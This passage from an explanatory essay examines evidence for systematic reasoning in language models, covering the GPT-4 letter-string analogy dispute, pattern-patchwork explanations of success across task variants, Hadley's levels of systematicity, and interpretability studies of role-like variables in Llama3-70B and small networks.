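- GPT-4 reasoning in words alone improved somewhat, but did worse than both people and the version with code.
- Asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had guessed among the possible distances.

The preprint's comparison was uneven because GPT-4 without code could give only an answer, while the version with code could also explain its reasoning. The published paper's controls largely remove that problem. The version with code is also unlikely to have relied on memorised puzzles, since it did equally well on a new alphabet.

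Performance described as "about as well as people" can still be uneven across types of puzzle. In the preprint, the version with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%). It solved none of the 20 that involved repairing a sequence, 6 of the 20 that involved sorting one, and 64 of the other 80 (80%).

Many of the errors on repairing and sorting puzzles followed a different but defensible rule. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must transform h r q a j. The answer is j r q a h if the rule is to sort the letters by the made-up alphabet, but h a q r j if it is to swap the second and fourth letters. Answers based on a defensible alternative rule made up 46% of the model's errors in the preprint and 38% in the published paper, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study. Marking them wrong understates what both the model and people can do.

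Lewis and Mitchell replied to the preprint that the puzzles don't require counting. To solve the example above, you only need to see that n comes after t and s comes after c, not that t is the ninth letter. They had also tested this ability separately, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in the rearranged alphabets, and the previous letter 97% of the time. They added that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, which the altered alphabets were meant to prevent.

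Webb and colleagues replied in the published version that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 had come up with the conversion itself. That is a reasonable defence of the combined system, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could find the rule without the conversion.

The two control tasks test different steps, which may explain why GPT-4 could name the next letter but not the distance between two letters. To solve a puzzle, the model has to identify how t relates to n and then apply the same relation to c. Lewis and Mitchell's check tests the second step, since the relation is given in the question. The distance test comes closer to testing the first. GPT-4 may therefore have had trouble identifying the relation even though it could apply it, which would make it hard to tell whether it failed to count or failed to recognise the structure. The two checks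 also used different alphabets and different releases of GPT-4.

Lewis and Mitchell showed that these models' answers depended on details that hardly affected people's answers. Webb and colleagues showed that difficulty with positions in a list explains much of the drop on shuffled alphabets, and that a model with the right tool can overcome it. That difficulty can't explain the drop on matrices with a moved blank, or the effect of story order.

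Neither side tested reasoning models. The narrower title of Lewis and Mitchell's 2025 journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, suits the evidence better. *I-RAVEN-X*, by Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, used another set of matrix puzzles and found that reasoning models handled a wider range of values better than ordinary language models did, but still had trouble when the puzzles contained uncertain information.

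### What success on every version shows

A model that solves every version of a task might still not use the rule that the tester has in mind. Ana's puzzle has nearly four billion versions if the names come from a list of 1,000, but only four combinations of wording and order. Four narrow patterns are enough to solve them all:

| Wording and order | Pattern that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
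| "Taller", original order | Pick the fourth name in the text |
| "Taller", facts swapped | Pick the second name |
| "Shorter", original order | Pick the third name |
| "Shorter", facts swapped | Pick the first name |

(Ben appears twice in the base task, so Cho is the fourth name.) A model with this table would never make a mistake on the puzzle, but it couldn't handle a fourth person. Versions with four people would reveal this limit, unless the model also had patterns for those. No finite test can exclude every such patchwork, but testing many kinds of change makes a patchwork less plausible, because it would need more and more special cases to match one short rule.

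Testing a random sample of versions can put an upper bound on how often a model fails, but only for the range sampled. If a model solves all 300 versions in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of that range. For Ana's puzzle, 1% is about 40 million versions, and the bound does not apply to puzzles with four people.

Training can also produce high scores on a family of task variants without teaching a broader method, as it did when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the Alice in Wonderland template. Vegner and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but it had learned nonexistent connections between streets. When the researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

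The strength of the evidence also depends on how new the tested combinations are. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Suppose a learner has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim".

- Weak systematicity means understanding "Mary loves John". The sentence is new, but Mary has already been a subject and John an object.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences, as long as each word has already appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.
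- Strong systematicity means also understanding words in positions they have never occupied, for example if Mary had only ever been an object.

Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split of SCAN tests only weak systematicity. They also doubt that anyone can test strong systematicity in a large model whose training data are unknown.

All of this concerns behavioural systematicity, the pattern of a model's answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, the internal states that stand for things. In a model with representational systematicity, "John" contributes the same thing to the internal state whether John loves someone or is loved. The pattern table for Ana's puzzle gives systematic answers without representing anyone's height.

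If a task can't be solved without systematic representations, success on it is evidence that the model has them. Vegner and colleagues emphasise that it is very difficult to show that a task meets this condition, so they recommend examining the model's internals as well.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can often read information out of a model's internal states, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues cite, a network had to combine several hidden quantities. It failed on new combinations of them, even though the researchers could recover the quantities from its internal states. Researchers can get better evidence by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

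In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested the open-weight model Llama3-70B on two rules, ABA and ABB. Given the ABA examples "dog cup dog" and "pen sky pen", for instance, the model should continue "lamp tree" with "lamp". They chose the words at random, so knowing what the words mean could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

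They traced its method to three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another:

1. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and mark whether the last one plays the role of A or B.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in later layers find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example.

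To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word took the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying the output of the relevant heads between the prompts pushed the model towards the answer the other rule would give. When they disabled the heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers had this effect only once nearly all of them were disabled.

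This is good evidence that the model used something like variables on this task. But the marks for A and B also contained traces of the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest might explain why content affects models' reasoning. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) similarly proposes that models give inconsistent answers when the links between words and their roles interfere with one another, but does not test this experimentally. Yang and colleagues examined only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results don't explain the 5% it got wrong.

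Taylor Webb, who defended GPT-4 in the letter-string dispute, worked on this research and its follow-up. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same two rules and varied the training data. They then replaced the internal mark for A with the one for B, or the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

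| Training data | Switched to the other rule |
|---|---|
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 rules | close to 100% |
| Every word able to play either role | 98% |
| Every word always in the same role | close to 0% |

The networks in the first and last rows did well on new prompts like those in training, although the test found almost no sign of the internal marks. Li and Webb then put words in the role they had never played in training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if every word had appeared in only one role during training. This is like handling "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", and ordinary test prompts had not revealed the failure. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed even after the same kind of training.

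A low figure in the table doesn't prove that a network has no rule, because the network could represent one in another way. The results also come from small networks, whose method only partly matched Llama's. Still, some networks with a small vocabulary developed the marks long after their scores had stopped improving. Two models can therefore have the same score on a family and use different methods.

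The type of network mattered much less than the data. Even simple networks without attention developed the marks of systematicity when the training data were varied enough. This partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint, since the same design can produce a systematic network or an unsystematic one. But it also shows that varied training can produce systematic networks without built-in rules.

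Structured representations don't guarantee systematicity either. Aizawa's machine builds its sentences from parts, but it can write "John loves Mary" without being able to write "Mary loves John". A richer language wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Eponon and colleagues also describe Aizawa's example of a grammar that can put "not" in front of any sentence. It can produce "John loves Mary", "not John loves Mary", "not not John loves Mary" and so on, without ever producing "Mary loves John".

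Aizawa compares the situation to astronomy. Mercury and Venus always appear close to the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a special assumption to get this result. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the two planets' orbits lying inside the Earth's. Eponon and colleagues argue that training from human feedback and prompting for written reasoning are like Ptolemy's assumption, because they make models more systematic without making systematicity follow from the models' design.

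That is a fair criticism of an explanation, but it doesn't make a model's answers any less systematic. In practice, Aizawa's argument means that testers who find symbol-like parts inside a model still need to check which combinations it can handle.

### What different results allow a tester to conclude

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Failures move between versions when the model tries again | The model is unreliable on this task | Whether some versions are slightly harder for it |
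| The model keeps failing the same versions | Its behaviour on this family is unsystematic | Why it fails them |
| It keeps failing versions that people find equally easy, and passes the control tasks | General difficulty and a missing operation are unlikely causes | Whether it relied on recall or knowledge, or missed the structure |
| It gives the familiar answer to near-miss variants, but solves reworded ones | Resemblance to a known task misleads it | How many other tasks have this effect |
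| It succeeds once a tool removes one obstacle | That obstacle explains much of the failure, and the model with the tool can do the task | Whether the model could do it alone |
| It solves all the isomorphic variants but fails near-miss variants | Its method tolerates new surfaces but misses some changes of structure | Which other changes it misses |
| It solves a large random sample of both kinds | Its behaviour is systematic within the range sampled, with a known limit on the failure rate | What it does outside that range, and by what method |
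| Changing its internal marks for roles also changes its answers as the rule predicts | It uses role-like variables on this task | Whether it uses them on other tasks |
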